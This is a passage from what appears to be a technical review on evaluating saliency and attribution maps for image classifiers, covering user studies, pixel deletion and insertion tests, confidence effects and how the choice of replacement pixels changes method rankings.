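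These averages overstate how often a classifier is wrong, because two thirds of the images were ones it had misclassified. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy for the normal mix of unaltered images. On ImageNet, using a confidence threshold to accept or reject the classifier's labels, without human input, gave 80.8% accuracy. People who saw only the classifier's label and confidence reached 84.8%, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. The map of the eye-catching object was among the heatmaps that helped, so the gain did not depend on information about the classifier.

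They then compared the accuracy of people's decisions with how well each heatmap matched the annotated box, using 150 correctly classified images from each set. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a test of whether the map yields a box with IoU above 0.5. All other correlations were between -0.12 and 0.07. Even at the highest correlation, IoU accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between images.

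The design probably understates the true correlations. About 160 participants were divided among five conditions, so only around two people judged each image with a given explanation, which makes the accuracy for a single image very noisy. The test compares images within one method, so it is good evidence that a well-placed heatmap does not guarantee a good decision. It included only two attribution methods, too few to show whether methods with higher average scores help people more.

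### User studies with other tasks

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether 1,150 participants could learn to predict a model's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, and most also saw attribution maps. They then predicted its answers on seven new images without maps. Withholding the maps at this stage stops them from helping merely by giving away the answer.

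The first model separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps. A pointing game with boxes around the animals, however, would have counted a map that faithfully highlighted the snow as a miss.

Maps also helped, though less, when the task was to learn how a model told two families of leaves apart. None of the six methods helped with a third model, which often confused kit foxes and red foxes. The deletion test, a common measure of faithfulness that removes the highest-scoring pixels, did not predict which methods were useful; if anything, Colin and colleagues found a weak relation in the opposite direction. This finding is based on six methods in the two tasks where maps helped, and it assumes that deletion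 measures faithfulness well.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps and found a similar split between tasks. Maps most consistently helped people detect a bias in a model. They rarely helped people classify images themselves, except as feedback for learning to tell similar categories apart. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without explanations, 55% found some benefit, 70% found no effect in at least one comparison and 30% found some harm, and a study could count in all three groups.

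Müller also found that a map's placement mattered surprisingly little. In one study, people guessed ages from photographs equally well with normal and distorted maps. In another, well-placed maps led people to agree with the model whether or not it was right. The review included studies regardless of quality, and only 53% of them reported a statistical analysis, so its percentages are a rough guide.

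For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings are a poor substitute for measured performance, because the studies in Müller's review often found that maps increased trust without improving decisions. *SketchXplain* (2026) compares attribution maps with line drawings and tests how well people interpret them under time pressure. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts diagnosed skin conditions with help from a model that displayed both attribution maps and named concepts. After each decision, they reported whether the model's suggestion or its concepts had influenced them. The study of ResNet-34 by Nguyen and colleagues remains the most direct evidence on localisation scores.

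### Why faithful maps can fail to help

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that researchers often treat a test of faithfulness as a test of usefulness. The fox experiment shows one way a map can be faithful without being useful. The map can correctly show that the model used the ears without showing whether their length, shape or colour mattered. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps became less useful as similarity increased. Similarity was high for all the fox maps. In the studies Müller reviewed, adding information about what the model had detected in the highlighted region consistently made maps more helpful.

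A saliency map can also be faithful to the model without answering the user's question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a map that highlights a husky's fur. The map may explain why the model predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", but it is irrelevant to someone who wants to know why the model predicted a dog rather than a cat.

Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible. The evidence for this is stronger when people use explanations to answer questions about a model than about an image. In the husky experiment, people were slightly worse at predicting the model's answers with maps of eye-catching regions, computed without the model, than with no maps. But people who only had to judge whether an ImageNet label was right did about as well with such a map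 as with Grad-CAM.

Finally, a faithful map can make a wrong answer more convincing. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the classifier is right or wrong. A participant who sees the dog highlighted may accept the wrong breed, although the map shows only that the classifier used the dog. Attribution maps can mislead experts too. In one medical study in Müller's review, the maps improved doctors' diagnoses when the disease was present but also led doctors to diagnose it in healthy patients.

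## Tests that delete or insert pixels

Tests that remove or restore pixels in order of their attribution scores need no human annotations, but their results depend on what fills the removed pixels and on the model's initial confidence. Some recent attribution methods optimise the test score directly, so a good score for these methods doesn't mean the same thing as a good score for others.

### Flipping pixels and perturbing regions

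An early version of the test, pixel flipping, used handwritten digits. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed LRP, a method that passes the class score back through a network's layers and divides it among the pixels. Their network took pixel values from -1 for white to 1 for black. Almost every pixel in the digit images is close to -1 or 1, so multiplying by -1 swaps black and white. They flipped pixels with high scores and tracked the network's average output over 1,011 threes and 983 fours.

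Some of the high scores fell on blank pixels, such as the gap at the top of a 4, where a stroke would turn the digit into a 9. The output for the correct digit fell quickly when these pixels were flipped, which supports the idea that the network used empty space as evidence. But pixels in a photograph have no opposite value to flip to. Bach and colleagues warned that a grey box might hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

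Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the test to photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, on the reasoning that a region matters if arbitrary changes to it lower the class score $f$. Starting from the intact image $x^{(0)}$, they randomised the square with the highest attribution score, then the next, and so on, which gives a series of images $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(L)}$. The result for one image is the area over the perturbation curve:

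$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right)$$

If a map ranks the important squares first, $f$ falls early, so a higher AOPC is better. Samek and colleagues randomised the first 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, and repeated the procedure ten times to average out the random values.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three, ahead of gradient maps and deconvolution, an older method that projects a network's activity back to the pixels. All five researchers had worked on LRP, though they argued that nothing in the test favoured it. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, gradient maps did worse than a random order. The network used for SUN397 had been trained on MIT Places, and on test images from that dataset gradient maps did better than random, at least for the first squares. The researchers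 attributed the difference to how much SUN397 differs from the training images, so a method's score on one dataset may not carry over to another.

### The deletion and insertion algorithms

Petsiuk and colleagues continued the removal until no original pixel was left, and added a second test that works in the other direction. Their deletion test has five steps:

1. Compute the attribution map for the predicted class and sort the pixels from highest to lowest score.
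2. Record the probability of that class for the intact image.
3. Set the next $N$ pixels to a constant value, which is zero in the published algorithm, and record the probability again.
4. Repeat step 3 until every pixel has the constant value.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve (AUC). A low area is good.

The insertion test uses the same order but starts without the image's detail:

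1. Sort the pixels as before.
2. Blur a copy of the whole image heavily and record the probability of the class.
3. Replace the next $N$ blurred pixels with the original ones and record the probability again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the copy matches the original.
5. Compute the area under the curve. A high area is good.

The published pseudocode for insertion gives the intact image as the input for step 2, apparently by mistake, instead of the blurred copy.

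Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels by replacing them with a plain colour rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse colours that remain. They insert pixels into a blurred image because pasting a region onto a plain background creates sharp edges that act as false evidence. An oval region, for example, might look like a balloon. The blurred background also gave every method a higher score, and other replacement values can change the results further, as the next section explains.

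For a curve with $n$ equal steps and recorded probabilities $h_0, \ldots, h_n$, the trapezoid rule gives

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_{i-1} + h_i}{2}$$

Suppose the probability is 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 after removing 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels. The averages over the four intervals are 0.65, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the deletion AUC is 1.15 / 4 = 0.2875. A worse map of the same image might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, for an AUC of 0.4875. Both curves have the same endpoints and differ only because the pixels are removed in a different order.

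Some papers instead leave out $h_0$ and average the probabilities after each step, which gives 0.175 rather than 0.2875 for the better map. The difference shrinks as the steps get smaller. With the 112 steps that Nourelahi and colleagues used, it would be about 0.004 for a curve that falls from 0.9 to 0.

A faithful map can also score well on insertion and less well on deletion if an image contains more evidence than the model needs. Suppose that either a dog's face or its body is enough for the model to predict "dog", and the map ranks the face first. Inserting the face raises the probability of "dog" at once, but deleting it has little effect while the body remains.

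### RISE's scores on ImageNet

In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues used both tests to compare RISE with three other methods on the ImageNet validation set. Two of these were occlusion with a sliding square of 64 by 64 pixels and LIME, which hides random segments of an image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
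|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE did best in every column, although the deletion scores were close. The design of the test probably gave it some advantage, because RISE's random masks set parts of the image to zero, much as the deletion test does. Grad-CAM never runs the model on an image with missing parts. RISE also needed 8,000 masked copies of each image for ResNet50, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass.

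Insertion scores were better on ResNet50, but all four methods had better deletion scores on VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that the values were better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier, which does not explain the deletion scores. ResNet50 may have given higher probabilities throughout, which would raise the areas under both the insertion and deletion curves.

### Reversed orders, infidelity and information curves

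Samek and colleagues called their order "most relevant first". Other tests remove the least relevant pixels first, which reverses the meaning of a high score. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, the probability should stay high during the early removals, so the area under the curve should be large. Wróbel and colleagues used this order in 2026 and treated the flattest curve as the best. They called the test "pixel deletion", so a reader who assumed the usual order would rank their methods backwards.

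Least-relevant-first deletion and insertion produce the same images in opposite order if both use the same replacement value, so the areas under their curves are equal. For example, removing the lower-ranked half of an image's pixels gives the same result as inserting the upper-ranked half into an empty image. Petsiuk's version of insertion differs because it starts from a blurred image. Some papers plot the share of images classified correctly instead of the class probability, as the CLIP tests in a later section do.

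All these tests use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, also tests their size. It subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the image $x$ and compares the actual change in output with the change that the scores $\phi$ predict:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I} \left[ \left( \phi^\top I - \left( f(x) - f(x - I) \right) \right)^2 \right]$$

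Lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reverses the sign so that higher values are better. In this formula, $\phi_i$ is an effect per unit of change in pixel $i$, so a map of total contributions, such as one from Integrated Gradients, must first be divided by the difference between the image and the reference.

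For example, take $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, with a perturbation that sets one of the two variables to zero at random. The scores $(2, 1)$ match both possible drops in output exactly, so the infidelity is 0. The scores $(20, 10)$ rank the variables in the same order and so give the same deletion curve, but their infidelity is $(18^2 + 9^2)/2 = 202.5$.

The choice of perturbation can change how maps rank by infidelity. If the perturbation always removes the whole input, any scores that add up to the total drop of 3 have zero infidelity. This includes $(0, 3)$, which gives no credit to the more important variable. Yeh and colleagues showed that many existing attribution methods minimise infidelity for some particular perturbation, so the evaluators' choice may favour one method over another.

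Performance Information Curves, which Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed in 2019, change the horizontal axis of the insertion test. The test still restores the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image, but it plots performance against the amount of information in the partly restored image, estimated from its compressed file size. Performance is either accuracy or the class probability relative to that of the intact image, and a larger area under the curve indicates a better attribution. Restoring a patch of clear sky adds less information than restoring an equal area of fur, so it moves the curve less far to the right.

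### Why scores depend on the model's confidence

Suppose a second network outputs half the first network's probability at every step of the worked example. The better map's deletion AUC falls from 0.2875 to 0.144, and the worse map's from 0.4875 to 0.244. The worse map on the second network appears to beat the better map on the first, although neither ranking of the pixels has changed.

Nourelahi and colleagues found this effect when they compared ordinary networks with versions trained to resist deliberately altered images. The resistant networks were much less confident. On images that both versions classified correctly, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an average probability of 0.89 and the resistant one 0.56. For AlexNet, the figures were 0.79 and 0.41. The resistant networks did better on deletion for every group of attribution methods, while the ordinary networks did better on insertion.

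Differences in the maps are unlikely to explain this reversal. For a photograph of a pay phone, CAM gave similar maps for the two versions of GoogLeNet, but one map scored better on deletion and the other on insertion. Across ten networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. For individual images, pooled across networks and attribution methods, the correlation between confidence and deletion score was 0.78. Deletion and insertion scores had a rank correlation of 0.86. A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good, so maps that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using either test to compare models whose confidence differs.

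AOPC has the opposite bias to deletion AUC, because it measures the size of the drop. In the worked example, the better map's AOPC is 0.58 on the first network and 0.29 on the second, so the more confident network now looks better. Samek and colleagues also found that AOPC rose with accuracy as they trained a network on small images, and suggested that better networks produce more meaningful heatmaps. But if training also made the network more confident, AOPC could have risen without any improvement in the maps.

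One remedy is to rescale the curve. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, average the probability curves over all test images and then stretch the result to run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde{h}_i = \frac{h_i - \min_j h_j}{\max_j h_j - \min_j h_j}$$

The area under the new curve is the normalised AUC. For both networks in the worked example, it is 0.319 for the better map and 0.542 for the worse one. Jeanneret and colleagues used it to compare their own network, HiT, with other vision transformers. HiT computes each class score as a sum of separate contributions from the patches, and its maps did best on the normalised scores.

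Rescaling removes a difference in confidence only if one curve is a stretched or shifted copy of the other. For example, if two networks choose between two classes and the second network's logits are always half the first's, both choose the same label for every image, but their normalised AUCs can differ. If the difference between the first network's logits is 4 for the full image, then 2, 1, 0 and 0 as pixels are deleted, its normalised AUC is 0.44 and the second network's is 0.36. The softmax is nonlinear, so the two curves have different shapes, which rescaling cannot correct. A steep normalised curve can also mean that a few missing patches easily disrupt the network, whatever the quality of the map.

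These problems are much smaller when researchers compare attribution methods on the same network and images, because every method's curve for a given image starts at the same probability. Jeanneret and colleagues did not normalise in that case. Images that the network classifies confidently still affect the average more, because their probabilities can fall further.

### Training an explainer on the test score

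Deletion and insertion scores can be used to train an explainer. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network this way. Its method, AHA, takes an image and a class and outputs an attribution map. The classifier it explains, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, stays fixed. At each step, the explainer outputs a map, the classifier processes partly deleted and partly restored versions of the image, and training adjusts the explainer's weights to lower the deletion AUC and raise the insertion AUC.

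Both tests begin by sorting the pixels, which gives no useful gradient for training because a small change in a pixel's score usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally swaps two pixels. Schinagl and colleagues replaced the sort with a soft version in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. The resulting masks fade regions out instead of cutting them out, so the test scores change smoothly with the map.

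Training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors, and generating each map then took 0.016 seconds. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements, AHA scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion. TIS, a method that removes subsets of patches from the transformer's input, scored 0.142 and 0.638. With three further training steps on each test image, AHA improved to 0.122 and 0.649. Those steps optimise the same measures used in the test, so the improvement is weak evidence of greater faithfulness.

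Measures that AHA was not trained on give better evidence. Schinagl and colleagues compared AHA, without the extra steps, with three other methods on 5,000 images that the classifier labels confidently. One of them, MDA, also optimises deletion and insertion, but searches separately for each image. MAS is a variant of the two tests that takes the size of the scores into account. ROAD fills removed regions with a noisy blend of their surroundings, so that the classifier can infer less from their shape. The last three columns give the difference between the two directions of each test, and higher is better.

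| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.236 | 0.722 | 0.486 | 0.174 | 0.463 |
| TIS | 0.196 | 0.761 | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.232 | 0.856 | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| AHA | 0.147 | 0.862 | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |

AHA led TIS by 0.151 on the measure AHA was trained for but by only 0.012 on ROAD. MDA led TIS on the first measure but trailed it on ROAD. The scales are not strictly comparable, but the change of order suggests that part of these methods' gains is specific to how the test removes pixels. AHA still came first on ROAD, so its advantage is not entirely an artefact of its training. On the full validation set, TIS outperformed AHA on a simpler test that darkens the image wherever the map's scores are low. The class probability rose for 45.6% of images with TIS and for 36.8% with AHA.

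A high score shows that changing the pixels in the given order quickly changes the output, but not that the model relied on those pixels in the intact photograph. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with Integrated Gradients. At the start of the paper's deletion test, removing pixels in the order given by this method lowered the class score faster than using any other method's order. But after 10% of the pixels were removed, a picture of a Swiss mountain dog had lost most of its score and still looked almost intact. The deletions had in effect produced an adversarial example, an image with small changes that mislead the network.

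An explainer trained on single pixels could learn to do the same. To prevent this, Schinagl and colleagues ranked square blocks between 8 and 32 pixels wide, varied their size and position during training, and penalised isolated peaks. These measures make it harder to exploit single pixels, but they also bias explanations towards compact regions, which may not match what the classifier uses.

A trained explainer can also be out of date. Without the extra steps, AHA does not run the classifier on the image it is explaining, so its map is a prediction based on the classifier's behaviour during training. Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and retrained a copy of the classifier. The copy then correctly labelled every picture of sunglasses that had a circle. The old explainer at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses, and its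 maps moved to the circle only over several steps of further training against the new classifier.

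## How the choice of replacement pixels changes the results

Every deletion or insertion test needs a replacement value for the removed pixels, because a convolutional network cannot process an image with a hole in it. If the filled image is out-of-distribution, the output may fall for that reason alone, and the curve looks the same as it would if the removed pixels had contained evidence the model was using.

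Researchers have not agreed on a replacement value. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows Petsiuk and colleagues in using zeros for the deletion test and blur for the insertion test. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's average colour for both. One reason is that Integrated Gradients usually takes a black image as its reference, so a test that also filled with black would match that method's assumption.

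### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet images. When they covered half of each image at random, a ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which fit a grid of black squares better than the photographs. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with what remained visible. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

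The bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues tested four sets of maps on the same ResNet-50: its own LIME maps, LIME maps of a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, LIME maps of a vision transformer, and random maps. Blacking out the highest-scoring squares changed the predicted label about equally fast for all four. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* reports that removing pixels in random order even lowered VGG-16's output faster than removing them in the order given by Grad-CAM, probably because Grad-CAM's order removes compact regions while a random order scatters damage over the whole picture.

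Jain and colleagues found similar bias when they changed the replacement to the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random pixels. Blur caused less bias, but they could still roughly make out the class of a fully blurred image, so blurring had kept some of the evidence.

Whether a filled image is out-of-distribution also depends on how the model was trained, so a person can't tell just by looking at the image. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compares two ResNet50 networks. The one trained with a newer procedure that heavily alters the training images kept recognising the right class when patches of uniform colour covered much of the picture, but the standard network did not.

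### Eleven replacement values on one network

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how far the replacement value decides which attribution method wins. They computed deletion scores for over 15 methods on a ResNet50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet validation images, and then repeated the test with other replacements. The full set has eleven:

- a single colour: zero, the dataset's mean or median colour, the image's own mean colour, or a random colour;
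- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution;
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area;
- a version of the image with the magnitudes or the phases of its Fourier transform scrambled.

The deletion ranking changed substantially with the choice of replacement pixels, so a ranking based on only one choice might not hold under another reasonable one.

Picard and colleagues computed insertion rankings from 14,000 explanations, and these looked much more stable. They argue that this stability is misleading. At every step of both tests, they measured the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image in the network's feature space. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

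The shapes of the curves account for part of this contrast. A deletion curve is high only at the start, while most of the photograph is intact, so most of its area lies there. A good insertion curve rises early, so it has a large area even where much of the photograph is still missing. Picard and colleagues suggest that methods score well on insertion mainly by returning the network to familiar input in few steps. The same methods can do this under different replacements, but that consistency is not evidence that they found what the network used in the intact photograph.

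A repeat of the test on a vision transformer used nine replacements and 6,000 explanations. Deletion was as unreliable as before. Insertion was somewhat less stable than on the ResNet50, so even its apparent stability may depend on the network.

### Two correct orders for a linear model

The disagreement arises even in a fully transparent linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, which Picard and colleagues analyse. Setting variable $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. Their noise replacement adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the variable instead of overwriting it, so on average it raises the output by $0.5\,w_i$.

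Take weights $(3, 1)$, input $(0.2, 1)$ and $b = 0$:

| Alteration | Average output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | – |
| First variable set to zero | 1.0 | -0.6 |
| Second variable set to zero | 0.6 | -1.0 |
| Noise added to the first variable | 3.1 | +1.5 |
| Noise added to the second variable | 2.1 | +0.5 |

The second variable ranks as more important under zeroing, while the first ranks higher under noise. Both rankings are valid because they measure different things. Zeroing measures how much a variable's present value contributes, which is little for the first variable because its value is small. Noise measures how strongly the output responds when a variable changes.

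The choice of replacement also affects which attribution methods are optimal. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input all rank variables by $w_i x_i$. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, rank them by $w_i$. Picard and colleagues find the first group optimal when the replacement is zero and the second optimal when it is noise, and they extend both results to insertion.

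Picard and colleagues state that ranking variables by weight gives the lowest deletion score under added noise, but this has the sign wrong. Adding noise to a variable with a positive weight raises the output, so disturbing the smallest weight first gives the lowest curve. Ranking by weight is optimal only if the test measures the size of the change, as in the comparison above. Their main conclusion holds either way. If the input is $(1, 1)$, zeroing ranks the first variable first, while the lowest curve under added noise comes from disturbing the second variable first.

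### Removing evidence and staying in-distribution

Picard and colleagues judge a replacement by whether it removes the evidence and keeps the image close to the training data. They measure removal by how far the logits fall as the replacement covers more of the image. None of the usual replacements did both, as those that removed more evidence also moved the image further from the training data. Several were not neutral even on their own, since the ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to an image that contained nothing else.

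They conclude that the right replacement differs from model to model. A grey rectangle looks empty to a person, but a network may have learned to associate it with something. Their own replacement is an image that leaves the network's last hidden layer, $f_\ell$, as close to zero as possible. They keep the average Fourier magnitudes $r$ of the dataset, so that the image has roughly the frequencies of a photograph, and search over the phases $\varphi$:

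$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\left( \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}) \right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns magnitudes and phases back into pixels. If the search succeeds, only the final layer's constant terms produce the logits. The resulting images differed clearly across nine ImageNet models.

This replacement achieved a better trade-off than the others, but the comparison favours it. Picard and colleagues measured evidence by the logits, which the final layer computes directly from the features they had driven to zero. As they point out, zero features also limit the distance to the training data, because the nearest training image can be no further away than the one with the smallest features. This limit is not guaranteed for partly filled photographs, which most steps of a deletion test use. Better values on these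 two measures don't show that the resulting rankings of attribution methods are more faithful.

### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues instead keep the imperfect replacements and change the score. They built 40 versions of the test from five replacements, four sizes of image region and two ResNet50 networks, and used each to rank six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet images. Removing the most important regions first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first gave 23.

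The reversals affected the top of the rankings. When the most important regions were removed first and replaced with regions copied from random training images, Integrated Gradients ranked above LRP and the plain gradient. With the same removal order, it ranked last of the three when a diffusion model filled in the missing regions. When the least important regions were removed first, Integrated Gradients ranked last with the copied regions and first with the diffusion model.

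Blücher and colleagues trace much of this to $R$, the average area under the curve when regions are removed in random order. $\mathrm{MIF}$ is the area when the most important regions are removed first, where lower is better, and $\mathrm{LIF}$ is the area when the least important are removed first, where higher is better. If a harsh replacement gives $R = 0.2$, even a perfect map can improve on the random order by at most 0.2 on $\mathrm{MIF}$, but by up to 0.8 on $\mathrm{LIF}$. If a mild replacement gives $R = 0.8$, these limits are reversed. $\mathrm{MIF}$ therefore separates the methods well only when $R$ is high, and $\mathrm{LIF}$ only when $R$ is low.

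Their symmetric relevance gain, or SRG, adds the two improvements, and $R$ cancels:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - \mathrm{MIF}) + (\mathrm{LIF} - R) = \mathrm{LIF} - \mathrm{MIF}$$

A random map has an average SRG of 0, and the highest possible SRG is 1 whatever the replacement. SRG gave only 7 different rankings across the 40 versions, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring lower-ranked methods. The scores also varied less across versions. The variance of LRP's SRG was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for its gain in the first test and 0.0128 in the second. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) adopted SRG for this reason, and filled removed regions with each image's mean colour.

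Picard and colleagues reply that the stable rankings Blücher and colleagues found with SRG do not hold for a wider set of replacements. They computed SRG for 12 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with 10 replacements, and they report that the ranking depended on the replacement as much as it did for deletion and insertion. They think the earlier rankings were stable because none of Blücher and colleagues' five replacements removes evidence thoroughly.

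The two experiments differ in other ways that could matter. Twelve methods have far more possible orders than six, and closely matched methods swap ranks easily. Picard and colleagues also define their scores with logits, whereas Blücher and colleagues use probabilities, and the argument about room for improvement relies on a score between 0 and 1. The reply still shows that the choice of replacement matters under SRG, though SRG may well reduce the problem for the simple replacements that most papers use.

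A stable ranking can still be consistently wrong, because SRG still favours methods that use the same replacement as the test. When the test filled regions by simple inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 if computed with the same inpainting and 0.40 if computed with the mean colour. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that the lower score still beat every other kind of method, the best of which was LRP at 0.35. But that difference of 0.07 is larger than the 0.02 between LRP and the next method, at 0.33, so a mismatch could reorder methods with closer scores.

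### Inpainting

Inpainting fills a gap with content that matches its surroundings. Simple algorithms extend the neighbouring pixels inwards, and Samek and colleagues used one to compare VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Diffusion models, which learn to generate realistic images, can add whole objects. *IBO* (2024) uses one to fill the removed regions in microscope images of tissue, where a black square would not resemble anything in the training data.

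When Blücher and colleagues removed regions at random, diffusion inpainting kept the probability of the original class higher than the other four replacements they tested. They took this as a sign of reliability, because the network could still use the regions that remained. Picard and colleagues would count the same result against diffusion inpainting, since the probability may have stayed high because the evidence that was supposed to be removed is still there. The probability alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

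Picard and colleagues describe a case where the evidence survives deletion. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes it. The diffusion model then fills the snow back in, because the rest of the image still shows a dog in a snowy landscape. The network's output hardly changes, and the faithful map gets a bad score. In another example, a scattered mask and a more structured one led to reconstructions with the same content, so two very different maps would have received similar deletion scores.

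Realistic images can also mislead. A diffusion model may paint in an object of another class, which lowers the original class's probability by adding evidence against it. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that an image can look plausible to people without belonging to the distribution of the training data. Inpainting measures what a region adds beyond what its surroundings imply, so it can understate the importance of a region that the network relies on heavily but that is easy to guess from its surroundings.

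### Correcting the score or the output

Qiu and colleagues kept the same altered images but weighted each one by how closely it resembles the training data. They trained a separate network to assign the weights, which range from 0 for a fully grey image to 1 for one that resembles the training data as closely as the original does. Their score, Deletion+, multiplies the class probability by this weight at each step before computing the area under the curve.

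With this correction, a map can improve its Deletion+ score by making the image strange quickly, because the weight falls as the image becomes stranger and a lower score is better. Qiu and colleagues also used these weights to build RISE+, a variant of RISE. For a ResNet50 on VOC, the ranking of the two methods depended on the score. RISE+ did worse than RISE on ordinary deletion (0.212 against 0.187) but better on Deletion+ (0.083 against 0.120). The Deletion+ result is weak evidence for RISE+, since the method and the score use the same weights.

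A newer proposal, by Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, corrects the model's output. They show a vision transformer that finds a tumour in an intact brain scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts and leave the tumour visible. Some shift towards "healthy" is reasonable when patches are removed at random, because some of them contain tumours. But the shift persisted when the researchers kept the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

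MCal leaves the model unchanged and applies a small learned correction, $Wz + b$, to its logits $z$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for an altered image matches the original prediction for the intact one. Maps from LIME and from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored better for the corrected model in a test of whether the top-ranked regions alone preserve the model's confidence.

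MCal takes little compute and needs only the logits, but its training target is questionable. If the black patches cover the whole tumour, the target is still "tumour", even though the model's prediction should change once the evidence is hidden. Such a simple correction can make "tumour" more likely for images in general without restoring the missing evidence. The maps also describe the corrected model, which can respond to altered images differently from the model in use.

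### Dropping patches in transformers

Vision transformers allow a more direct solution because they can process fewer patches than usual. Jain and colleagues left out the patches they wanted to remove, without replacing them, and kept the remaining patches in their original positions.

With this method, the transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes and mostly kept their original label, even with large parts of the image missing. When a label changed, the new one was usually related to the old. One transformer classified a flatworm with patches missing as a "sea slug", whereas the ResNet-50 had classified it as a "crossword puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". The four sets of maps now also differed in their effect. Removing parts of the image according to the transformer's own LIME maps changed its predictions fastest, followed by the maps of a second transformer with a different random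 start. The ResNet's maps and random maps had little effect.

The results depend on how patches are removed as well as on the architecture. Jain and colleagues found that black squares caused less bias in a transformer than in a ResNet-50, and that dropping the patches reduced the transformer's bias further. Results from Sridhar and colleagues' brain-scan transformer show that black patches can still cause problems. Picard and colleagues found unstable rankings on a transformer, but they also replaced pixels, so their result is not evidence against dropping patches.

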